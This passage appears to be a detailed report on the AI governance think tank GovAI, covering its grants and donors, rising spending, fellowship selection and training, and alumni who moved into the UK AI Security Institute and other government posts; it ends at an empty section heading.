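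One of the smallest grants has the fullest public explanation. When GovAI left Oxford, it asked for $257,000 to set itself up as a non-profit. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for projects meant to improve the far future, paid $177,000, and another funder paid the rest. The budget covered legal and other expenses, pay for the first two hires, and three months of Markus Anderljung's salary while he set up the organisation, according to *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021).

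Asya Bergal, the fund's chair, guessed that GovAI's impact had come mostly from training people who went on to do good work there and elsewhere. She also found several of its reports informative, including one on China's AI strategy and one on the failed plan for international control of nuclear weapons. She saw a risk that GovAI would lose some of the academic prestige that had attracted recruits at Oxford, but hoped that its reputation and connections would make up for the loss. Bergal wrote in a personal capacity, but she worked at the time for Open Philanthropy, GovAI's main funder.

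### Jaan Tallinn and the smaller donors

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the other donor who appears repeatedly in the public record. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which allocates money using what it calls the S-Process. Each evaluator estimates how much good the next dollar would do at each applicant, and how that changes as the applicant receives more. The donor similarly estimates the value of deferring to each evaluator. Software then simulates possible allocations, and the donor can adjust the result. The fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) describes the process as deliberately designed so that an applicant needs only one enthusiastic evaluator.

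In the first half of 2021, GovAI itself received only $17,000 through this process, from another donor, the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. Tallinn gave $253,000 to support two academics, Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart, in their work with GovAI. He then gave GovAI $591,000 in the second half of the year, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), and $116,000 in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*.

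The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $756,000 for GovAI. Of that, $696,000 was a matching pledge, which GovAI could collect only by raising money from other donors, and the remaining $60,000 came without this condition. To claim the full pledge, GovAI would need to raise $696,000 if Tallinn matched gifts one to one, or $232,000 if he gave three dollars for every dollar raised. The fund boosted the scores of applicants who accepted matching pledges, because it wanted to draw in new donors and make recipients more independent.

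The evaluators' support for GovAI varied widely. The six on the fund's main track recommended nothing for it, even though one of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, sat on GovAI's board. Three evaluators on a track concerned with fairness recommended $318,000, and three on a track concerned with freedom recommended $7,000. The remaining $431,000 came from a simulated evaluator that averaged everybody's estimates. This pattern is consistent with many people rating GovAI fairly highly but few ranking it first.

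GovAI names its larger donors each year but does not usually say how much each one gave. For 2021, it listed Open Philanthropy, Tallinn, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and a donor who gave through Effective Giving. In 2023 the list included the Waking Up Foundation, the Fickel Family Foundation and an anonymous donor, and small donors gave more than $100,000 in total. Frank Batten IV, several anonymous donors and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, joined the list in 2024.

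When a donor is anonymous, outsiders have to take GovAI's word that it is following its rule against taking money from companies. After GovAI published its 2021 report, a reader asked about a donor unfamiliar to him. GovAI removed the name because the donor wanted to stay anonymous, and said the donor was a non-profit with funding from outside the AI industry.

### What counted as a large grant

GovAI's early grants were small compared with those received by some of its academic neighbours. Open Philanthropy gave Yale about $300,000 in 2017 for Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI. The next year it offered the Future of Humanity Institute up to about £13.4 million over three years, much of it conditional on hiring good researchers. In 2019 it put $55 million over five years into founding the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown. The Leverhulme Trust, a British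 research funder with no particular tie to effective altruism, had already committed £10 million over ten years to the Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge.

The Georgetown and FHI grants were very large for their time. If Open Philanthropy made a single big bet on AI policy expertise before 2023, it was the founding grant to Georgetown, in Washington. That grant averaged $11 million a year over five years, a level GovAI did not reach until 2025. Open Philanthropy's known grants to GovAI total less than a third of it.

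Cambridge's older centre, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn co-founded, received much smaller gifts. It got $145,000 from Tallinn in the first half of 2021, plus $37,000 for a collaboration with the Berkeley charity. In the same round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund directed $495,000 to the Berkeley charity's collaboration with FHI.

Each of the early grants to GovAI itself could change what it was able to do, though none would have stood out in the budget of an established think tank. The $450,000 grant in 2020 was small for Open Philanthropy but equal to about a third of what the Long-Term Future Fund spent that year, which EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) puts at $1.4 million. The $177,000 for setting up the non-profit was 18% of the fund's payouts in that grant round. The December 2021 grant was worth about $1.27 million a year to an organisation with ten core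 team members.

The $3 million figure for the early period leaves out a good deal. GovAI must also have used some of FHI's money before 2021, though the hiring freeze left much of the big FHI grant unspent. GovAI's early cost was therefore more than $3 million, but nobody has published accounts that show the exact amount.

The early grants paid to train the people who were ready for government posts in 2023. Most of the grants in the table paid for later cohorts and a bigger organisation. By then Open Philanthropy was funding a proven group in a crowded field, which was a safer decision than the one it made in 2020.

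Open Philanthropy also funded a rival of sorts at Oxford, so GovAI did not take all the money for the subject with it when it left the university. The grant to Oxford, for an AI governance initiative, was $5,423,018, more than any single grant to GovAI from Open Philanthropy listed above.

### Spending tripled in two years

| Year | Spending | Growth on the year before | Full-time staff at year end |
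|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.9 million | | about 20 |
| 2024 | $6.07 million | 56% | 30 |
| 2025 | $11.9 million | 96% | 40 |

All these figures come from GovAI, which completed its first audit in 2025, covering its 2024 accounts. Its spending per full-time staff member rose from about $200,000 in 2024 to almost $300,000 in 2025.

Part of the reason is the new London office. Spending on facilities and equipment rose from roughly $0.6 million in 2024 (10% of all spending) to roughly $2.4 million in 2025 (about 20%), including the one-off cost of fitting out the office. GovAI also ran a much larger fellowship, and it pays fellows without counting them as full-time staff.

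Salaries, fellows' pay, visas and taxes took about 60% of the budget in both years. GovAI puts fellows, researchers, managers and operations staff in the same category, so its accounts do not show what the training programmes cost. The grant records do not show this either, so any figure for the cost of training one person is an estimate.

### Dependence on one funder

In its report for 2023, GovAI called Open Philanthropy its largest funder to date and expected a new commitment from it to cover most expenses for the next two years. GovAI also promised to widen its group of donors to become more resilient, and planned to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024.

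A year later GovAI repeated its aim of diversifying its funding and moved the planned fundraising hire to 2025. Its report for 2025 no longer included that aim. The report named eleven new operations staff, including a general counsel, an office manager and two hiring specialists, but nobody with a fundraising title. GovAI did set up a separate contact address for donors.

Open Philanthropy's share of GovAI's funding seems to have changed very little. It supplied about two-thirds of the $3.8 million GovAI raised in 2021, if that total includes the December grant, as seems likely. Its 2024 increase to the 2023 grant and its awards from October 2024 to June 2025 add up to $11.2 million, or 63% of the $18 million GovAI spent in 2024 and 2025. The comparison is rough, because some of the money was for later years, which lowers the true share, and the May 2025 grant is missing, which raises it.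 Even so, there is no sign that the plan to diversify worked.

Other donors did give more in absolute terms, since they covered the remaining third or so of a much larger budget. But a dominant funder can discourage the donors who might replace it. If Tallinn's evaluators expect Open Philanthropy to cover any shortfall in GovAI's budget, then an extra dollar from Tallinn mainly saves Open Philanthropy a dollar, and they will rank GovAI below groups with no such backer. This could help explain why GovAI received nothing from the main track in 2025, although the evaluators may simply have preferred other applicants. Matching pledges partly reduce the problem because they reward GovAI for finding new money.

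General support limits how far a funder can steer the work, since GovAI does not have to agree each project in advance, but GovAI still has to ask again when the money runs out. Open Philanthropy made at least eight separate grants to GovAI between October 2024 and June 2025, counting the combined pair in February and the one in May with no stated amount. It is unclear why it split the money this way, but an organisation with a lease and 40 staff has good reason to care about its main funder's opinion before the next decision. The two were also connected through Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy and sat on GovAI's advisory board until 2024.

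None of this shows that Open Philanthropy changed GovAI's conclusions. It more likely affects which people and questions get support, because researchers it finds unpromising have few other sources of money on this scale. A field that depends on one funder's judgement can end up with experts who share that funder's blind spots, even if each of them works freely. GovAI would also struggle to replace the money quickly. Based on the figures for 2024 and 2025, its other donors would have to give more than two and a half times as much to keep it at the same size.

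## How the programmes select, train and place people

GovAI runs three training programmes: the Seasonal Fellowship, the Research Scholar posts, and the Policy Program, which teaches people who already work in the US government or at think tanks. The fellowship is the largest. Fellows in London join a Research Track or, since summer 2026, an Applied Track for work such as communications and operations. By early December 2026, GovAI was also advertising a post for people who want to start an organisation. It comes with a year's salary and $150,000 in seed money from other funders.

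| Programme | Length | Pay | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal Fellowship, Research Track | Three months | £12,000 in London, $21,000 in Washington | Newcomers and people moving from neighbouring fields |
| Seasonal Fellowship, Applied Track | Three months, London only | £12,000 | People with skills in operations, communications, events, policy or fundraising |
| Research Scholar | One year | Usually £75,000–95,000 in London, $100,000–150,000 in Washington | People who already know something about AI governance |
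| Policy Program | 12 weeks, five hours a week | None, but free to attend | US government and think-tank staff |

### Getting in

Candidates for the fellowship starting in London in January 2027 had to apply by mid-July 2026. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* sets out three rounds. Candidates first send a written application, and promising ones take an automated abstract reasoning test of about 20 minutes. In August, those who pass the first round do a paid work test from home. In September, GovAI interviews the remaining candidates and checks their references, and in October it tells them the result.

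GovAI looks for clear and even-handed writing, relevant expertise, and good judgement about which research is feasible and worth doing. It also looks for "team fit", meaning openness to feedback, intellectual honesty, comfort in expressing uncertainty, and a serious interest in a career in AI governance. It does not require a degree, although it expects the best candidates to have done graduate study or to have relevant experience.

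The reasoning test is fairly new. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025* lists only a written application, a work test and an interview. GovAI probably added the reasoning test because of the number of applicants, since a computer can mark thousands of short tests but a person has to read each work test.

The fellowship began as a group of four people with very little structure. Emma Bluemke, GovAI's research manager for about two years, turned it into an organised programme, and it then grew quickly. The counts below come from GovAI.

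| Year | Fellows | Applications | Fellows as a share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | – | – |
| 2023 | 24 | 670 | 3.6% |
| 2024 | 36 | 9,700 | 0.37% |
| 2025 | 81 | 18,000 | 0.45% |

GovAI's annual report gives two totals for participants in 2025, 74 in Garfinkel's introduction and 81 in the chapter on training. The higher number fits GovAI's statement that the fellowship grew by 125% from 36. Garfinkel was describing the full-time fellowship, so the other seven may have been part-time, but GovAI does not explain the gap. With 74 fellows, the share would be 0.41%.

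The percentages are only rough admission rates, because many people apply in one year for a place in the next. For example, GovAI set a deadline of 22 November 2026 for its summer 2027 fellowships. It held a single application round for its first Washington fellowship while considering start dates in both autumn 2025 and winter 2026, according to GovAI's *DC Fellowship 2025/26*. If every application had been for the following year, the rate would be 5.4% for places in 2024 (36 out of 670), 0.84% for 2025 (81 out of 9,700) and about 0.56% for the roughly 100 places planned for 2026. Either way, the admission rate fell from several percent to below 1%.

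GovAI took the 2024 jump in applications as a sign of growing interest in the field, and noticed more mid- and late-career applicants. Interest surely grew after ChatGPT, but wider advertising, or AI tools that make applications quicker to write, may also have contributed to a fourteenfold rise in a single year.

With this many applicants, even a good test lets through many of the wrong people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 180 of 18,000 applicants (1%) are outstanding, and that the first round passes 90% of them and 5% of everybody else. Then 162 outstanding candidates and 891 others go through, so only 15% of those who remain are outstanding. Now suppose that colleagues recommend 500 people, of whom 10% are outstanding. The same round passes 45 outstanding candidates and about 22 others, so 67% of those who remain are outstanding. This is why GovAI needs several rounds and might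 value personal recommendations. *Research Scholar*, GovAI's advertisement for the one-year post, describes recommendations from GovAI's network as one of its best routes to strong candidates.

### The three months

GovAI pairs each fellow on the Research Track with a supervisor from its staff or wider network. Fellows spend the first two weeks exploring the field, then agree a proposal with their supervisor. A research manager helps them choose the most useful project and format, such as a report, journal article, op-ed or blog post. They then have about ten weeks to complete the project. Meanwhile, they attend weekly seminars, skills workshops, question sessions with outside experts, and meetings where fellows comment on one another's drafts.

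The Washington version follows the same plan, with weekly supervisor meetings and more attention to the US political system. GovAI wants fellows there from a range of political backgrounds and welcomes promising undergraduates. It can sponsor short visas for London but not for Washington, where fellows need an existing right to work. According to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, government staff and think-tank researchers who already live in the city may be able to join part-time.

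Applied Track fellows attend the same kinds of seminars but work on projects that GovAI or a partner organisation has proposed. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* gives examples: organising a series of events, managing policy engagement, designing a course for policymakers, planning an AI safety organisation's outreach, writing memos for live policy debates, and automating an organisation's internal work. GovAI started the track because the field was short of people for such jobs. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* lists operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement specialists among the most sought-after. GovAI planned the first round as a trial and has since advertised the track for winter and summer 2027.

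### Teaching people who already have the job

The Policy Program works differently, because its current participants are already in or near government. It began in 2023 as an eight-week pilot open to graduate students and professionals. A remote 12-week version followed in 2025, and 16 people completed it. For the round that ran from September to December 2026, GovAI invited think-tank researchers and staff of the US executive branch and Congress, including interns, military personnel and national laboratory employees. They did not have to work on AI already.

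Participants read for three hours a week and meet for two hours in the evening, online or at GovAI's Washington office. They study how companies build general-purpose AI, the chips and energy it needs, its effects on the economy and national security, and proposals to regulate it. GovAI lets them list the programme on a CV only if they attend nine of the 12 sessions, write a short memo or op-ed, and pass an oral exam.

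The course takes about 60 hours, roughly an eighth of a full-time fellowship, so it cannot turn a newcomer into a specialist. But GovAI does not have to find participants jobs, and a congressional aide who can tell a sound proposal from a weak one may matter more than another researcher. In 2025, 90% of survey respondents said they would strongly recommend the programme. This shows that they liked it, which is much easier to achieve than improving the advice they later give.

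### Finding a job or staying on

GovAI encourages fellows to discuss jobs with its staff and contacts, but does not promise them a job. By its own count, about 60% of former fellows have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after finishing. Much of the help with placement seems to be informal. When GovAI advertised for a talent programme manager in 2026, the possible tasks included expanding a "referral pipeline" and building career support that continues after the fellowship.

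A fellow leaves with a piece of finished work, a supervisor who can vouch for it, and acquaintances who hear about vacancies, all of which employers in a young field can use. The fellowship may therefore be as useful for testing fellows over three months as for training them.

Some people go on to become Research Scholars, though GovAI also recruits scholars from outside. Candidates submit a written application, sit the reasoning test, do one or sometimes two paid work tests, and have two interviews. They must also explain convincingly how the post would help them have a large impact. Scholars choose their own work, usually meet a supervisor every week or two, and have a separate mentor. They can write papers, advise policymakers, organise meetings or start an organisation. GovAI says some of its most effective scholars spent most of their time on such practical work.

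The contract lasts 12 months and GovAI does not renew it. A scholar who wants to stay must apply for another post, such as Research Fellow, a staff job with a renewable two-year contract. In 2025 GovAI gave longer-term research posts to three former scholars, John Halstead, Sophie Williams and Matthew van der Merwe.

### Secondments

Scholars can also spend part of their year on secondment to a government or an international organisation, working there temporarily while remaining employed by their original organisation. GovAI has sent people to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. DSIT no longer exists. The UK government divided its work between two other departments and the Cabinet Office in 2026, according to the official page *Department for Science, Innovation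 and Technology*.

In its own secondment scheme, DSIT reimbursed the home organisation for the secondee's time up to the civil service pay band for an equivalent job, according to a 2026 brochure. The home organisation covered any pay above that. GovAI was not a partner in this scheme, so its terms may have been different. If they were similar, GovAI's donors covered part of the cost whenever a secondee earned more than the civil service band.

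A secondment gives the host a specialist for a limited time without creating a permanent post. In 2023, while the UK was setting up its AI Safety Institute and preparing the first global AI summit, GovAI wrote memos for officials and seconded people to DSIT. GovAI described the secondees as "implementation capacity", which suggests they helped carry out the work as well as giving advice. From 2024, two secondees supported the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit, which looks at how future developments might affect policy. GovAI researchers were also running a survey with the OECD on risk thresholds for advanced AI.

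Secondees return knowing how officials make decisions and whom to call. One participant in DSIT's scheme, Asiya Khan of the University of Plymouth, worked on ways to quantify harms from AI, first in the department and then at the AI Safety Institute. Khan found that government worked much faster than academia, and came to understand better how research informs policy. Researchers with that experience are less likely to write a long paper when officials need an answer within a week.

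The arrangement also gives the home organisation better access to government, which DSIT listed among the benefits to employers. Secondees to DSIT had to follow the Civil Service Code, which requires impartiality. But they expect to return to an organisation that wants to influence the department, and the Code can do little about the assumptions they bring.

### Lennart Heim's path

Lennart Heim went through most of these stages, from Winter Fellow to Research Scholar to staff researcher. He arrived with limited experience and specialised in compute governance, which means regulating AI through the chips and data centres it depends on. He appears on at least a dozen of the more than 60 outputs that GovAI lists for January 2023 to March 2024, including papers on cloud providers, data centres and export controls. He then left to lead technical governance work at RAND and remained an adjunct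 fellow at GovAI.

GovAI says Heim became a leading figure in the field in just two years, and calls him "in many ways an advertisement" for its training. His case shows how the stages can build on one another. Three months was enough for GovAI to see that he was good, and the later posts gave him time to master a subject that governments would soon need. He also chose his subject well, or was lucky, since interest in controlling chips grew sharply during those years. But organisations advertise their best cases, so Heim's career is weak evidence of what happens to a typical fellow.

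The same path is also harder to follow now. GovAI hosted 13 Research Scholars from the start of 2023 to spring 2024, when it was taking 24 fellows a year. In 2025 it had 81 fellows but only 15 scholars, 11 of them new. Even if all 11 had come from that year's fellows, only about one fellow in seven would have stayed on. Most fellows now have to find the second and third stages of their training elsewhere.

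### Where the process can fail

People already in the field have a say at almost every stage. They recommend candidates and supervise projects, and GovAI's *Research Fellow* lists helping to assess new scholars and fellows among a staff researcher's tasks. Former fellows also join the staff. GovAI's *Michael Bennett* says that Bennett was a Winter Fellow in early 2026 and now helps to run the London fellowships. He had spent a decade as a political philosopher, so the network does admit outsiders, but he had already completed a fellowship at SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. Interviewers may also see good judgement and "team fit" most readily in people who reason as they do, and experts chosen this way are likely to make the same mistakes.

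GovAI accepts applications from anywhere, and candidates take a reasoning test and a work test before anyone interviews them. It recruits across party lines in Washington and piloted a mentoring programme for women in 2025. It has also built a database of its alumni's careers, which it plans to use to improve selection. The database will help GovAI find people who go on to get influential posts, but it will not measure whether they judge well once they have them.

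Three months is also very short. Dafoe estimated in 2018 that a newcomer might need several months to get up to speed, and fellows have to do that and finish a project in 12 weeks. GovAI partly avoids the problem by choosing people who already know a relevant subject, such as economics, cybersecurity or China. An experienced economist may only need to learn about AI and meet the right people, but may be unable to leave a job for three months. GovAI sometimes makes exceptions for senior candidates, and it planned a Senior Visiting Fellowship for 2025. In late 2026 it still described a programme for senior visitors as something a new employee might pilot.

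Supervision may be the tightest limit on growth. The London and Washington fellowships run on the same dates in 2027, so if GovAI takes about 100 people a year, around 50 will need a supervisor at once. GovAI had 17 researchers at the end of 2025 and hoped to add 25–50% in 2026, bringing the total to between 21 and 26. Without outside help, each researcher would have to supervise about two fellows on top of their own research. GovAI anticipated this in its report for 2023, and a year later it said that the rising quality of fellows' work had helped it expand outside supervision considerably. It has also hired more research managers, and in Washington each is responsible for about ten fellows. Outside supervisors can offer views that GovAI's staff lack, but GovAI has less control over how much time and care they give.

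The Applied Track adds a conflict of interest. The organisations that have proposed projects include the AI Security Institute, which hires GovAI's alumni, and two of GovAI's donors, Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. This arrangement gives fellows work that somebody needs and lets a possible employer see how well they do it. But a fellow on a Coefficient Giving project works for the main funder of the programme that pays their salary, and that funder may also decide on the next grant. The conflict hardly matters if the task is to plan an event or automate office work, but it matters more if the fellow is writing policy memos and comes to think that the funder's preferred policy is wrong. Research Track fellows have more protection because they choose their own topics.

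## Alumni in government and AI safety institutes

Jade Leung, who helped found GovAI, advised a British prime minister on AI for just over a year. No other alumnus appears to have risen as high in government, and employers' pages confirm very few others by name. GovAI reports further alumni at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the EU AI Office, the US Commerce Department and the US Senate but does not name them, so it is the only source for most of its record in government.

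### Jade Leung

After GovAI, Leung led the governance team at OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of AISI. In August 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, also made her his adviser on AI. AI Magazine (2025) reported that she would answer directly to Starmer and split her time between Downing Street and the institute.

She no longer holds either post. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would step back from both full-time jobs at the end of that month because of personal circumstances. It said she would become vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and take up a part-time visiting fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. GovAI's website still listed her old posts in late November.

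Her new posts seem to be only advisory. The Cabinet Office describes the work as strategic advice on AI safety and security, and mentions no budget, staff or authority over testing. By late November the institute's directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

As chief technology officer she had more direct control. She helped build the research staff and their programme of work, at an institute with £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources. AISI's *About* gives the backgrounds of several others who shared the leadership. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Ian Hogarth, the chair, was a technology investor. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield,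 had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The institute has no regulatory power, so none of these leaders could order a company to hand over a model or delay its release.

As the prime minister's adviser, Leung worked on much more than safety. In a farewell tribute, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, credited her with securing an AI deal between Britain and Ukraine and with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government makes it easier to build data centres. Such tributes are generous, and many officials must have worked on both. Still, the growth zones are awkward for the donors' strategy, because in 2020 Muehlhauser gave faster AI progress as an example of a goal that might do good or harm, and data centres help speed it up. Donors who fund a person don't control what that person later works on, which can include policies they would have hesitated to fund.

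Leung also promoted the institute abroad. She travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the next year, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by The Star. The visit may have helped, but Australia also had the example of several other countries that had already set up similar bodies.

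### Why the posts opened in 2023

Early in the AI boom, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He later recalled them telling him that the pace of AI progress surprised even them. He announced the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the first global AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* justified the institute on the grounds that governments could write effective policy only if they understood the technology better. That year, the United States also issued a long executive order on AI, and the European Union prepared to pass its AI Act.

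All three needed staff who could follow a technical evaluation and explain it to a minister or an official. GovAI wrote in its 2023 report that governments and companies were struggling to hire or train such experts. GovAI was one of few places that trained people for this work, and it took only 36 fellows across 2022 and 2023. Leung had studied AI governance for years and worked at a frontier developer, when hardly anyone had done either.

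Ordinary civil service recruitment was too slow for the people AISI wanted to hire, who were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains how AISI avoided the ordinary process. British law normally requires fair and open competition for civil service jobs, but the Commission, which regulates recruitment, can allow exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. AISI approached the Commission in 2024, arguing that it had to grow quickly and could not find the skills elsewhere in government.

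The Commission responded by piloting what it calls Class Approvals. AISI could hire a small number of people for agreed types of role without asking permission for each person, provided it put them through several technical and behavioural interviews. It had to report regularly on how it used the approvals. The Commission later raised the department's allowance for such exceptions and extended the method to other organisations. It also publishes the exceptions it approves at senior grades.

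Hiring without open competition is a sensible way to recruit scarce specialists, and Leung praised it for letting the institute compete for them. It also makes personal networks more valuable, because somebody has to think of the candidate. A fellowship in London with visiting officials and a well-connected supervisor makes that more likely. There is no public evidence that any GovAI alumnus was hired this way, and any who were would have been tested in interviews like anyone else.

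Apart from senior leaders, AISI's staff can earn up to £145,000, and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay at AI companies to join. The £145,000 maximum is well above what GovAI pays its Research Scholars. Joining AISI can therefore mean a large pay cut for an engineer but a raise for a governance researcher, so the institute can recruit more easily from non-profits like GovAI than from the companies it tests.

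### Who else can be confirmed

The clearest case after Leung is Marie Buhl. Her career follows the path that the field-building model would predict, according to her profiles at GovAI, AISI and IAPS, a think tank that also trains AI policy researchers. She was a winter fellow and later a Research Scholar at GovAI, and studied how developers could show that a model is safe enough to release. She is now a research scientist at AISI, which had a team working on the same question, as Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, describes in *Reflections on AISI*. Her AISI profile gives no starting date and does not describe her current research.

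Ben Clifford worked with the government while he was at GovAI. According to GovAI's *Ben Clifford*, he helped with the Bletchley summit and the new institute, then managed the project that produced the first international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Before that, he had founded a start-up and run sales teams. He contributed more by getting things done on time than by supplying research.

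People also move from government to GovAI. According to GovAI's *John Lidiard*, Lidiard was a senior policy adviser in the British government and supported AISI's tests of how people might misuse AI before he became a Research Scholar in 2025. Calvin Duff, who appears in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, spent a decade in the Foreign Office before a GovAI winter fellowship. A list of alumni with government experience would include both, but GovAI cannot take credit for experience they gained before they arrived.

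| Person | Role at GovAI | Public post or work | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | Co-founder and leader | AISI chief technology officer | Until September 2026 |
| | | Prime minister's adviser on AI | August 2025 to September 2026 |
| | | AISI vice-chair and adviser to the AI Taskforce | After September 2026 |
| Marie Buhl | Seasonal Fellow, then Research Scholar | AISI research scientist | Start date not published |
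| Ben Clifford | Worked on practical projects | Bletchley summit, AISI and the international scientific report | 2023–2024, while at GovAI |
| John Lidiard | Research Scholar from 2025 | Senior policy adviser; support for AISI's misuse tests | Before GovAI |
| Calvin Duff | Seasonal Fellow | Foreign Office | Before GovAI |

Only Leung and Buhl can be shown to have moved from GovAI into a public-sector job, though others certainly have. GovAI reported fellows going to AISI in two of its last three annual reports, and former scholars doing so in the latest one.

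Two people are about 1% of the institute's staff, and even several more would be a small minority. The Civil Service's *Director AISI*, an advertisement for one of the institute's two top jobs that appeared by June 2026, gives a total of about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. The Star's figure of roughly 100 employees probably covers only the technical staff.

Even on a generous estimate, GovAI alumni would fall well short of a majority of AISI's staff. GovAI hosted 153 fellows from 2022 to 2025. If its figure of 60% in longer-term AI governance jobs held for all of them, about 92 would be working in the field, across governments, companies and think tanks in several countries. If one in five of those had gone to AISI, they would number about 18, or around 9% of its staff. Former scholars and employees would add a few more.

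GovAI was not the only training programme whose alumni joined the institute. ERA Fellowship's *Alumni outcomes* lists an Alexander Davies at AISI, apparently the Xander Davies who leads its red team, which attacks AI models to find their weaknesses. The ERA Fellowship also lists people who later went to GovAI, so adding up the alumni each programme reports would count some people twice.

Some of the people most responsible for AISI were not alumni of GovAI either. When Nitarshan Rajkumar left the civil service in 2024, Hogarth said he had done "an extraordinary amount" to make the institute happen, and Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative at the Bletchley summit, gave similar praise in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Rajkumar has written papers with GovAI researchers, but that does not make him an alumnus.

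### Brussels, the OECD and the international report

For the rest of Europe, there is information about which institutions alumni joined but not about who they were. GovAI wrote that some of its 2024 fellows had gone to the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It did not say how many had gone, how senior they were or what they worked on. GovAI's better-documented influence in Brussels came from current staff, such as Markus Anderljung, who helped lead the drafting of a code of practice under the Act.

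GovAI's two secondees at the OECD remained GovAI employees, so their secondments are evidence that GovAI had access to the OECD, but not that its alumni found permanent work at an international organisation.

Thirty countries took part in the international scientific report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired. Clifford managed the first version, for the Seoul summit in 2024. Claire Dennis, another former Research Scholar, also worked on it. The ERA Fellowship writes that she "led" the report, which seems to overstate her role, given that Bengio chaired it and Clifford managed it. Stephen Clare, now a GovAI affiliate, is lead writer of the next edition. People in these jobs influence how dozens of governments understand the evidence, but they have limited room for their personal views because so many countries have to accept the report.

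### Washington after the change of president

In late 2023 the Biden administration decided to set up a US AI safety institute within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. GovAI joined the institute's consortium of outside organisations in January 2024 and advised the department on semiconductor export controls. Some of GovAI's 2024 fellows then took jobs at the department. GovAI does not say which part they joined, so they may have gone to the bureau that controls chip exports rather than the safety institute. According to the ERA Fellowship, Gabriel Mukobi did work at the institute, but Mukobi's known link to GovAI is a paper written with its researchers.

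Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI after returning to office in January 2025. Americans who had joined the government in 2024 to carry out the order lost the policy they were hired to work on within months, and some may have lost their jobs. That June, the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Britain's change of government in July 2024 had much less effect on the people at AISI. Leung helped establish the institute under Sunak, a Conservative, then advised Labour's Starmer and received her new posts under Andy Burnham, also of Labour. British officials normally stay when ministers leave, whereas a new American president fills several thousand posts. Donors who pay to train advisers therefore get longer service from them in London than in Washington.

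GovAI responded by expanding its work in Washington and changing what it offered there. It describes both its fellowship and its policy course in the city as bipartisan. Its researchers studied how to promote American AI exports, whether data centres are cheaper to build in the United Arab Emirates, and how the Department of Labor could measure AI's effect on jobs, which the Trump administration had requested in its AI Action Plan. In its report for 2025, GovAI named the US Senate as a destination for alumni, whereas a year earlier it had named the Commerce Department. A single mention in each year is far too little evidence to establish a retreat from the executive branch to Congress.

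The American centre also has less room for specialists. It was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, compared with AISI's £66 million a year, or about $88 million at the exchange rate The Star used. By May 2026 the Trump administration was considering British-style rules for vetting AI models. If it adopts them, it will need evaluators quickly, much as Britain did in 2023, but many more people will have the training than did then.

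### AISI in 2026

AISI's reputation peaked in the spring. In April, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

In the dispute that followed in September, the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI regained access after 17 days and points out that only new legislation could give the institute a legal right to it. Without that right, a company or a foreign government can leave AISI's experts with nothing to test, however skilled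 and well connected they are.

The institute's leadership changed almost completely in about a year. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that the founding director, Oliver Ilott, took a more senior job in the technology department in 2025. Beaumont replaced him. By the end of November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell were directors, Irving had left, and Leung was vice-chair. A strategy that depends on people in particular posts has to keep supplying new people, because even a successful placement may last only two or three years.

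The kind of person AISI needs may be changing too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to rely less on testing models before release and to help build a British industry of independent evaluators, for example by advising on what the government should require when it buys evaluations. That would mean more work for people who understand regulation and procurement, and GovAI trains more of them than engineers. But while AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles, its non-technical staff have to meet the civil service's nationality rules, which exclude some of the fellows GovAI brings to London from abroad.

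### The criticism of donor-funded access

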